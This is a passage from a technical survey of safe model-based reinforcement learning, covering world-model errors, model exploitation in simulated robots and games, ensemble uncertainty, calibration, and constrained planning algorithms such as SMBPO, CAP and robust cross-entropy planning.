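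The dilemma is worse than the benchmark suggests. The benchmark's danger zones do not affect how the robot moves, so a model trained only on safe driving can still accurately predict a drive through one. The only missing information is that the zone is forbidden, which a sentence of text can supply. A drop, a patch of ice or a rotten plank changes the dynamics, and the model cannot learn what happens there from a description of the rule. Xue and colleagues first prove that their method finds every doomed state if the ensemble contains the true dynamics for every state and action, but they concede that this condition rarely holds in practice.

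The dilemma is therefore real, but it arises in fewer cases than Latyshev and colleagues suggest. An agent can avoid a hazard that is absent from its model's training data if someone can recognise or describe the hazard and if the states leading to it look and behave like something in the data. If either condition fails, someone has to collect unsafe data or the agent has to avoid everything unfamiliar.

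### Judging imagined scenes

Later work has tried to get more from human judgement with less effort. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) points out that ReQueST keeps people waiting while the computer searches for informative clips. On a car-racing game, each 50-step clip took over three minutes to generate, and the best ReQueST agent needed 75 clips, which meant waiting about four hours. In the paper's own method, DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the learned model instead. Ten games took five minutes, and the player could drive onto the grass on purpose because no real car was involved. The clips from these games were also more varied than those from the search.

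The person then watches 500 pairs of clips, says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. The reward model learns from a label between 0 and 1, where 1 means full preference for the first clip and 0 for the second. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the first is faster, the label is 0.75. Judgements about safety therefore affect the reward model more than judgements about speed.

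Asking about safety reduced the time the car spent on the grass, compared with asking only for preferences, but it also lowered the car's return, because the car slowed down for bends. The answers took hardly any longer to give. The car still kept almost entirely to the road when 60% of the answers about which of two safe clips was better were scrambled, but the method failed once more than about 15% of the answers on unsafe clips were wrong. These results come from only ten test drives per method and mostly from one person's judgements.

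Kazantzidis and colleagues state that their agents met no unsafe states during training, while a model-free agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. Their count excludes the 600 drives they first recorded to train the world model, which were mostly careful but included some deliberate unsafe driving to represent past failures. At 1,000 steps a drive, the recordings would match the model-free agent's total if about 8% of the steps were on grass. The actual share may well be much lower, but the count should still include those steps.

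The deliberate lapses reflect a recommendation by Kazantzidis and colleagues that the first data include past failures or controlled versions of them, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. This is a practical answer to the coverage dilemma when a minor accident resembles a serious one. Their method may also need far less data than they used. When they trained the world model on 25 drives instead of 600, the car's safety and return fell only slightly, although with 10 it could barely drive.

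### Offline training, then fine-tuning

ReQueST could do without accidents in its data because people pointed out the hazards. Without that help, the agent has to learn the hazards from the recordings, so the mix of safe and unsafe examples becomes important. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-constrained version of Dreamer on a fixed set of recordings, then let it continue learning in the environment. Their world model predicts cost as well as images and reward. The standard data contained 200 episodes each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random one. When they shifted the balance towards safe episodes, the agent earned high returns but often broke the cost limit. With mostly unsafe episodes, it became too cautious to explore. They attribute both failures to the world model predicting cost badly when one kind of example is scarce.

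Moving from recorded data to real experience is itself risky, because a policy often gets worse when its training data suddenly change. FOSP therefore freezes its offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and FOSP chooses between the two actions at random, favouring the one with the better balance of predicted reward and predicted cost. This way, the old policy protects the agent while the new one is still poor, and FOSP uses the old policy less often as the new one improves.

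Fine-tuning improved both return and safety on five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a series of goals around hazards, the return rose from 18.7 to 21.5 and the cost per episode fell from 1.4 to 0.2. Across the five tasks, the final cost averaged 0.54 per episode, compared with 1.77 for a planning version of SafeDreamer that learned only online. Two model-free methods ended at 27.7 and 51.8 after twenty times as many real steps.

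They do not include the harm done while making the recordings, however, which can only be estimated roughly. A Dreamer agent without safety constraints had a cost of about 85 per episode on PointGoal1. If the unsafe policy behaved similarly, its 200 episodes contain about 17,000 units of cost. Fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps, or about 500 episodes, and would add less than 1,000 units at a cost between 1.4 and 0.2 per episode. Nearly all the harm would then have occurred while the initial data was being collected. A company can fairly treat that harm as past only if it already owns such logs and does not have to produce them.

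Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The recordings included violations and failures, but not the obstacles used in the tests. On one of the three tasks, the arm broke the safety rule in 60% of 20 trials before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

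## How errors in the model become harm

Careful data collection reduces the errors in a dynamics model but does not remove them. Suppose the robot on the walkway drifts three centimetres towards the drop with every forward step, while its model predicts that it walks straight. Each prediction is nearly right, but after ten steps the robot is 30 centimetres to the left of its predicted position. If the plan allowed only 20 centimetres of clearance, the robot has gone over the edge.

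Choosing between plans makes model errors more dangerous. An agent compares many plans and takes the one with the best forecast, but that plan may rank first because the model overestimates its outcome the most.

### How far small errors can add up

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, bounds the error in a model's forecast for a policy. To apply it to safety, suppose that the harm at each step is scored between 0 and $C$, and that the model's probabilities for the next state are always within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the predicted probability of a fall on the next step is wrong by at most one percentage point.

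Let $V(s)$ be the true expected discounted cost of a policy from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the model's forecast of it. Each is the cost of the present step plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor:

$$V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]$$

Here $P$ stands for the true dynamics and $\hat P$ for the learned ones. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V(s')]$, gives

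$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')-\hat V(s')]}_{\text{gap inherited from later states}}+\underbrace{\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]\big)}_{\text{error from this one prediction}}$$

If $\Delta$ is the largest gap in any state, the inherited part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. The forecast $\hat V$ always lies between 0 and $C/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting a probability of $\varepsilon$ from one end of that range to the other changes the average by at most $\varepsilon C/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

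$$\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon C}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because the model can make a wrong prediction at every step, and each one can affect all later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the forecast can be wrong by up to 9.9. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can be wrong by up to 99, so a policy with a predicted cost of zero could have a true cost anywhere from 0 to 99.

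Safety budgets are much smaller than these margins. The usual Safety Gym budget, a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, is about 2.5 after discounting if the cost is spread evenly. Guaranteeing a forecast to within a tenth of that would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000025, or one part in 40,000.

Errors in the cost function add up more slowly than errors in the predicted state. If the predicted cost of each step is wrong by at most $e$, the discounted total is wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern over a fixed number of steps, where errors in the predicted state can affect the predicted return in proportion to the square of the horizon, while errors in the reward model add up linearly.

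The lemma overstates the danger partly because of how it adds up errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at every step, which soon amounts to more than all the probability there is. They track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the true one, and obtain a limit that no further argument can improve. For cost it is

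$$\Delta\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}-\frac{C}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives 9.0 instead of 9.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and 49.7 instead of 99 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

A robot stuck in a danger zone, at a cost of 1 per step for ever, would reach the new limit exactly if its model predicted a 1% chance per step of sliding out for good. Such cases are unusual because the error has to be as large as possible in every state the policy visits, always point towards lower cost, and never correct itself. A typical model is accurate in some states and poor in others, its errors partly cancel, and the environment often limits their effect, as the wall does when the robot drifts to the right. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to the forecast for a policy chosen at random, but it is more relevant to a policy chosen because its forecast was good.

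### Short rollouts from real states

Lobel and Parr's overlap argument also shows how quickly a long forecast can become useless. After $t$ steps, the share of the predicted distribution that no longer matches the true one is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1% after one step, 14% after 15, 87% after 200 and over 99% after 500.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which avoids long forecasts. MBPO picks a state at random from the record of real experience, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and trains the policy on the result. Because the starting states come from every stage of real episodes, the agent can practise the end of a long task without simulating the beginning. Sutton's Dyna did the same with $k = 1$.

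Branching has a price, because older policies chose the starting states and the current policy might not visit them. Janner and colleagues prove that the return in this mixture of real and imagined experience exceeds the true return by at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

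where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the terms with $\varepsilon_\pi$ and increase the term with $\varepsilon_m$. An earlier version of the bound, which assumed that a model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes, gave $k = 0$ as the best choice and so recommended not using the model at all. Measurements showed that models trained on more data cope better with a changed policy, which justifies short rollouts.

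In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and with 500-step rollouts the agent did not learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what Soft Actor-Critic achieved with 3 million.

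These tests measured return. Short rollouts are less suited to predicting cost, because a three-step forecast cannot include a collision five steps away. Latyshev and colleagues planned three steps ahead and calculated that a limit of one predicted violation per plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. An agent can add a learned estimate of the cost beyond the end of the rollout, but that estimate also has errors. In their experiments, the estimate was very high early in training, when the policy was unsafe, and the agent hardly explored.

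The length of a rollout can also depend on how reliable the model is at that point. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) limits rollouts according to how much the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree, and mixes in real data to keep the average disagreement below a set level. On simulated walking tasks with safety constraints, its agent matched model-free performance with 10 to 20 times fewer real steps and kept to the constraints about as well. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds a similar rule to MBPO.

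### The Doom agent

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors, then fails in reality. The classic example is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper uses a version of the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this model.

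In some episodes simulated by the model, the policy moved the agent in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the actual game. The policy's input included the model's internal memory as well as the current image, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the model's predictions.

Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the randomness of the imagined game with a setting called the temperature. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 episodes of the real game.

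| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies with nearly perfect imagined scores did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. The model had left out the hazard, so the policy did not need a trick to score well. Raising the temperature added noise, which brought the fireballs back and made tricks unreliable. Too much noise made the imagined game so hard that the policy learned less.

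Scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at 1.15, so the model's scores can't be used to choose the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber found the peak by playing the real game, where dying does no harm. With a physical machine, the failed tests at 0.10 and 0.50 would be part of the harm done during training.

A policy can train in a learned model without exploiting its errors. Janner and colleagues found that a trained hopper's return in the model closely matched its return in the real task, and that in their other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They attribute this to short rollouts, which give the policy few chances to benefit from the model's mistakes.

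### Why optimisation finds the errors

The return that a model predicts for a policy is the real return plus an error:

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]$$

An algorithm that maximises predicted return can raise it by improving the policy or by increasing the error in the prediction, and the predicted return alone doesn't show which has happened.

The same thing happens with cost. Imagine 1,000 candidate policies that each have a real cost of 30 per episode, when the budget is 25. The model's predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 3. About 48 of the policies will have a predicted cost below 25, and an agent that keeps only those will choose an unsafe policy every time. Searching more policies makes the lowest predicted cost more misleading, since it would be about 20 among 1,000 policies and about 15 among a million.

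Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, formalize this argument by defining a second learning problem in which the reward for each step is the model's error at that step. Under a smoothness condition, the model's error about any policy is at most a constant times the highest return in this problem. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore be used to find the policy that accumulates the most model error.

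Dann and colleagues use this to collect better data, by sending the agent where the model's errors are largest. They gave this method and a standard one 1 million real steps each. In the standard method, the agent collects data while pursuing reward, and the model learns to predict that data as accurately as possible. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each model and tested it in the real task. The policies from the standard models failed in three of four tasks, while those from the new models came close to the best possible return in all four. But the tasks did not penalize unsafe behavior, and beside a drop this method could be as dangerous as Dyna's bonus for untried actions.

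An error in predicted cost is usually worse than an error in predicted reward. If the model overestimates reward, the agent tries a disappointing policy, records the result and corrects the model, but if the model underestimates cost, the agent discovers the mistake by causing harm, which it may not be able to undo. Small errors also matter more under a safety limit, because the policy with the highest return often incurs all the cost the limit allows, so even a slight underestimate puts it over. Overestimating cost is safer but can be hard to correct, because the agent avoids the situations that would show the prediction to be wrong.

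*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that even a policy trained purely for safety, if it learns inside a model built from recordings, can favour unfamiliar actions that the model wrongly predicts will be safe. How an agent combines several estimates also matters. When Latyshev and colleagues trained several networks to predict long-term cost, using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, using the highest made the agent perform worse, and using the average worked best.

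### Errors that average accuracy hides

Developers usually judge a dynamics model by its average error on recorded data, which gives little weight to rare events. If one recorded step in 10,000 ends in a fall, a model that never predicts a fall is right about falls 99.99% of the time.

Dann and colleagues compared their model with a standard one on a simulated pendulum, whose motion is hardest to predict at the extremes. Their model had a larger average error (0.076 against 0.055) but less than half the error in the difficult regions (0.081 against 0.178). A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen the standard model despite its larger errors in those regions.

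A world model can also lose information about a hazard when it compresses what the agent has seen. Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. They describe a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the internal state no longer contains the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

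Sometimes a model's observations lack the information it needs to predict harm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a simulated vehicle that can overheat in a hot area. An infrared camera shows the vehicle's temperature, but an ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left the area. An agent trained on ordinary images might learn to avoid seeing the damage instead of preventing it, for instance by staying in the heat, and more data from the same camera would not correct this.

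A model can represent the current state well and still predict the effects of actions badly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) starts a simulated running robot and its world model from the same state, applies the same five steps of actions to both, and compares the resulting changes in the robot's speed. In three models, a simple readout could recover the current speed from the internal state, but the models' predictions of how actions would change that speed were worse than predicting no change. The overall change in their internal state looked realistic, but the small part that encoded speed moved too far and in the wrong direction.

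Models are trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs them to support good decisions. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. Vakalis compared five sizes of a published model on the running task. All five had small errors in predicting reward, and the largest was among the best. But the largest was also the worst at predicting the robot's motion, and its return collapsed. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, trained four kinds of model to steer a simulated robot around fixed and moving obstacles. The most accurate had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the two performed equally well. An ensemble had the second-lowest error but collided in 38% of episodes, compared with 12% to 18% for the others.

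### Ensemble disagreement

The most common warning sign of model error is disagreement within an ensemble of models. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. The agent can calculate this disagreement before acting, without taking any steps in the real environment.

Disagreement predicts error best one step ahead and close to the training data. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a world model that predicts how a block moves when a robot pushes it. One step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. By 15 steps it had fallen to 0.22. Vakalis found a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random.

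In long rollouts, low ensemble disagreement can be falsely reassuring. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model that Dreamer uses. Imagined rollouts that started in an unfamiliar state tended to drift back to familiar ones. The ensemble then agreed again, although the rollout no longer matched reality. Where the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own model, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

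A change in the environment is harder still to detect. Khan and Šiljak altered the physics in the middle of a run and compared each result with the same run without the change:

| Change | Error in the block's position | Ensemble disagreement | Mismatch with the next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Unexpected shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

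On the slippery floor, the model's error almost tripled while disagreement among the ensemble's models fell by a quarter. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did. Because friction never varied in their training data, the models had learned to make predictions without using the block's motion between images. Since none of them used this evidence, adding more models would probably not help. The ensemble had only three members, each trained far less than the published model, but the published model didn't use the block's motion either.

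The last column of the table shows the mismatch between the model's prediction and the image that arrived. This mismatch rose after all three changes. It is a more dependable warning, but the robot gets it only after taking the step.

Ensemble disagreement can also be a poor measure of danger, even when it reflects the model's uncertainty. When Zhaohui Wang penalised plans on which the ensemble disagreed, collisions rose from 26% of episodes to 34%, because the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, including narrow corridors near obstacles. A penalty for getting close to obstacles reduced the rate to 1%. A small network trained on records of past collisions reduced it to 14%, but collecting those records requires accidents. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent can observe everything relevant and the dynamics are smooth.

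### Calibration tests

A model is calibrated if its error bounds contain the true outcome at their stated rate. To test this, a developer sets aside some real experience, computes the model's 95% bounds for each outcome, and counts how many outcomes fall inside. If only 800 out of 1,000 do, the model is overconfident. The developer should repeat the test at every forecast length the agent will use, because bounds that are right for one step may be much too narrow for twenty.

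*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) applies such tests to a world model for a four-legged robot. The ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors correctly but understated their size, even one step ahead. The published method also feeds every member the average of all their predictions at each step, so their disagreement does not grow with the length of the forecast as the error does. Letting each member continue from its own predictions partly corrected this. Rescaling corrected the narrower bounds, which should contain about 68% of outcomes, but not the wider ones, which should contain about 95%. The wider bounds matter more for safety because serious accidents tend to be among the extreme outcomes.

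A model can pass a calibration test and still be dangerous. If 950 out of 1,000 outcomes fall within the model's 95% bounds, its overall coverage is exactly right, even if all 50 misses happened next to a steep drop. Developers should therefore test the states near hazards separately, which requires enough data from those states.

Conformal calibration sets the bounds from the model's past errors. In its simplest form, it takes a margin that would have covered 95% of those errors and applies it to new predictions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a version that limits the probability of accepting an action that leads to failure. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used for calibration, and a new policy or a wet floor can break that condition. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore updates the margin as new errors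 occur during operation, and evaluates each action by the worst outcome within that margin.

### Predicted against realised cost

The most direct check is to record the model's predicted cost for each new policy and compare it with the cost measured in real episodes. If the model predicts a cost of 20 per episode, and 25 real episodes average 32 with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 4. The average is then three standard errors above the prediction, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This check covers every source of error, including a hazard missing from the internal state, provided that the recorded cost captures the harm.

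The drawback of this check is that it reveals the model's errors only after harm has occurred. The 25 episodes in this example have a total cost of 800, 300 more than the model predicted. A rare catastrophe would probably not occur in so few episodes. Developers can do part of the check without new harm if they have records of past accidents. They can start the model from the recorded state a few seconds before each accident, give it the recorded actions, and count how many accidents it predicts. The accidents must not be in the model's training data.

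The remaining risk depends on how far each new policy departs from the last. Zanger and colleagues start from the real cost of the current policy and use the model only to predict how changing the policy would affect that cost. Their bound on the error shrinks as the change gets smaller and reaches zero if the policy stays the same, however inaccurate the model is.

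## Planning and training inside the model under a safety limit

Even with an imperfect model, the agent has to find a policy that achieves a high return and keeps its cost within the safety limit. An ordinary optimiser maximises only predicted return, so the designer has to build the limit into the search. The designer can penalise predicted accidents, raise the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, discard action sequences that look unsafe, or weight cost against return with an adjustable multiplier. Many agents combine several of these methods.

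These methods reduce violations, in some experiments by more than 90%, but they do not guarantee safety during learning. The limit applies to the model's predicted cost, and the real cost can be higher. In most of the experiments below, a random or untrained policy also collected the first data without a safety limit.

### Penalising imagined accidents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) introduces SMBPO, an algorithm that adds a penalty for imagined accidents to MBPO, the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. The agent must also avoid states that make an accident inevitable, such as a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The designer does not have to list these, but the method assumes that the accident follows within $H$ steps. For the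 car, $H$ is the time it needs to brake to a halt.

In the imagined task, an unsafe state is a trap. The agent stays there for ever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. To find out how large $C$ must be, suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A fatal action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalty starts. After discounting, those first $H$ steps have a total weight of $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and all later steps together have a weight of $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The value of the fatal action therefore cannot exceed

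$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C<r_{\min}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives the following penalties.

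| Steps until the accident, $H$ | $\gamma^H$ | $C$ must exceed | Discounted total, $C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

The penalty grows exponentially with $H$ because discounting reduces the weight of a distant accident. If the accident follows within 10 steps, a penalty of about a tenth of the largest reward is enough. If it can take 500 steps, the total penalty has to be about 150 times the highest possible return of 100. A neural network then has to learn values in the thousands and still distinguish policies whose returns differ by one or two. Much smaller penalties, of 5 and 10, stopped Rahtz and colleagues' model-free agent from learning.

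Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would reduce the penalty for $H = 500$ to 0.65, but would also make the simulation lemma's bound on forecast error about 100 times larger. Underestimating $H$ is also dangerous. If the designer sets $C$ assuming that accidents happen within 10 steps, but they take 100, a fatal action can have a value of up to 59, while a safe one may have a value of 0.

This derivation assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. To allow for model errors, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and they value each action by the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state and at least one action has a pessimistic value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the recorded data, however, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value.

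The tested version of SMBPO departs from the theorem by averaging over an ensemble instead of taking the worst prediction, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. After each real episode, SMBPO refits the ensemble and recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It then runs 10-step imagined rollouts from recorded states and trains its policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps.

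Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged robot and a humanoid must not fall over, and the head of a half-cheetah must not touch the ground. Over five runs, SMBPO achieved similar or higher returns than four model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. MBPO without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the safety gain did not come only from taking fewer real steps. Fixing $C$ at higher values reduced violations further but slowed learning. These tasks suit the method because a robot that can no longer keep its balance soon falls.

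If outcomes are random, an agent facing a finite penalty will accept a slightly higher chance of falling for a large enough reward. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, which they did not test, but its conditions conflict. They call an action too risky if its chance of ending in an accident is at least $p$, and they assume that such actions lead to an accident within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their penalty formula works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, yet they also note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$.

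### Charging for uncertainty

SMBPO penalises only the accidents that its model predicts. CAP, the agent of Ma and colleagues, also charges for the possibility that the model is wrong. They prove that a policy's real cost is at most its predicted cost plus a multiple of the model's error along the predicted path. Suppose a function $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than that error. The agent can then search for the best policy that satisfies

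$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]\le d$$

If $\kappa$ is large enough, every policy that meets this condition in the model also keeps to the budget in reality. In a small environment whose states fit in a table, the agent can calculate $u$ from $n(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

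Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$. The bound shrinks very slowly. The error cannot exceed 1, yet on a grid of 64 squares with four actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is still 0.89 after 100 tries of each action in each square. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 8,000 tries of each action in each square.

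Ma and colleagues acknowledge that with so large a penalty there may be no policy that meets the limit. In practice they therefore use a smaller penalty and adjust its weight after every real episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment and $J_c(\pi)$ is the cost of the latest episode. The agent becomes more cautious after an episode over the limit and less cautious after one under it. For robots with too many states to list, CAP takes $u$ from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. This makes the method usable but gives up the guarantee, because $\kappa$ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

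On 100 randomly generated grids, agents trained with the adaptive penalty never violated the safety limit during training, and their policies were close to optimal. Agents with fixed penalties met the limit on average from the second round of training but kept violating it on some grids, because a penalty that suited one grid was too weak for another.

Ma and colleagues also tested CAP on a half-cheetah with a speed limit set at half the average speed of an unconstrained agent. They compared it with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

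| Agent | Real steps | Return | Final cost (limit 152) | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |

PPO-Lagrangian had not exceeded the safety limit after 100,000 steps, but only because it had not yet learned to run. By the time its return matched CAP's, it had exceeded the limit in 108 episodes, about 60 times as many as CAP. CAP also had a much lower rate of violations per episode, so shorter training was not the only reason it had fewer violations.

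The results were much weaker in a car-racing game, where the agent sees the track from above and any wheel skid counts toward the safety limit. CAP exceeded the limit in 93 of its 200 training episodes, and FOCOPS in 172 of 200. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 101 but never learned to drive. The limit in this game is zero, so every agent that starts to explore will break it. No episode can come in under a limit of zero, so the update rule can never lower $\kappa$.

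Ma and colleagues tested what adjusting $\kappa$ contributes by fixing it at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. The agents often broke the limit in both tasks at 0 and 0.1, and did not learn to run or drive at 10. An uncertainty penalty also gives no protection where the ensemble is confident and wrong, as it was on the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment.

### Searching for safe action sequences

An agent that plans each action, as PETS does, can enforce the limit by rejecting unsafe plans. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) developed such a planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*. It must learn both the dynamics and the cost, since the robot receives only a signal that it has just done something unsafe. Liu and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and limit the ratio between them in training, so that the cost model does not classify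 everything as safe.

At every step, the planner draws 500 random sequences of eight actions and runs each one through an ensemble of four or five networks. It averages the predicted rewards but takes the highest predicted cost at each step, so it can rule out a sequence if even one network predicts a collision. From the sequences with no predicted violation, it selects the 12 with the highest reward. If there are none, it selects the 12 with the lowest cost. As in PETS, it then refines the search around the selected sequences for up to eight rounds, and the robot executes only the first action of the best one.

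A simpler planner would subtract a large penalty for each violation and rank all sequences on one scale. This works poorly near obstacles. If only four of the 500 sequences are safe, the simpler planner still selects 12, at least eight of them unsafe, and centres its next round of candidates on their average. The robust planner uses only the four safe ones.

Liu and colleagues compared the two on Safety Gym tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals. They also included a planner that draws 5,000 sequences once and picks the best after subtracting penalties. All three used the same models, so the differences in results come from how they search.

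| Violations in the first 10,000 training steps | Robust planner | Same search with penalties | Random search with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier layout | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder layout | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier layout | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder layout | 96 | 578 | 509 |

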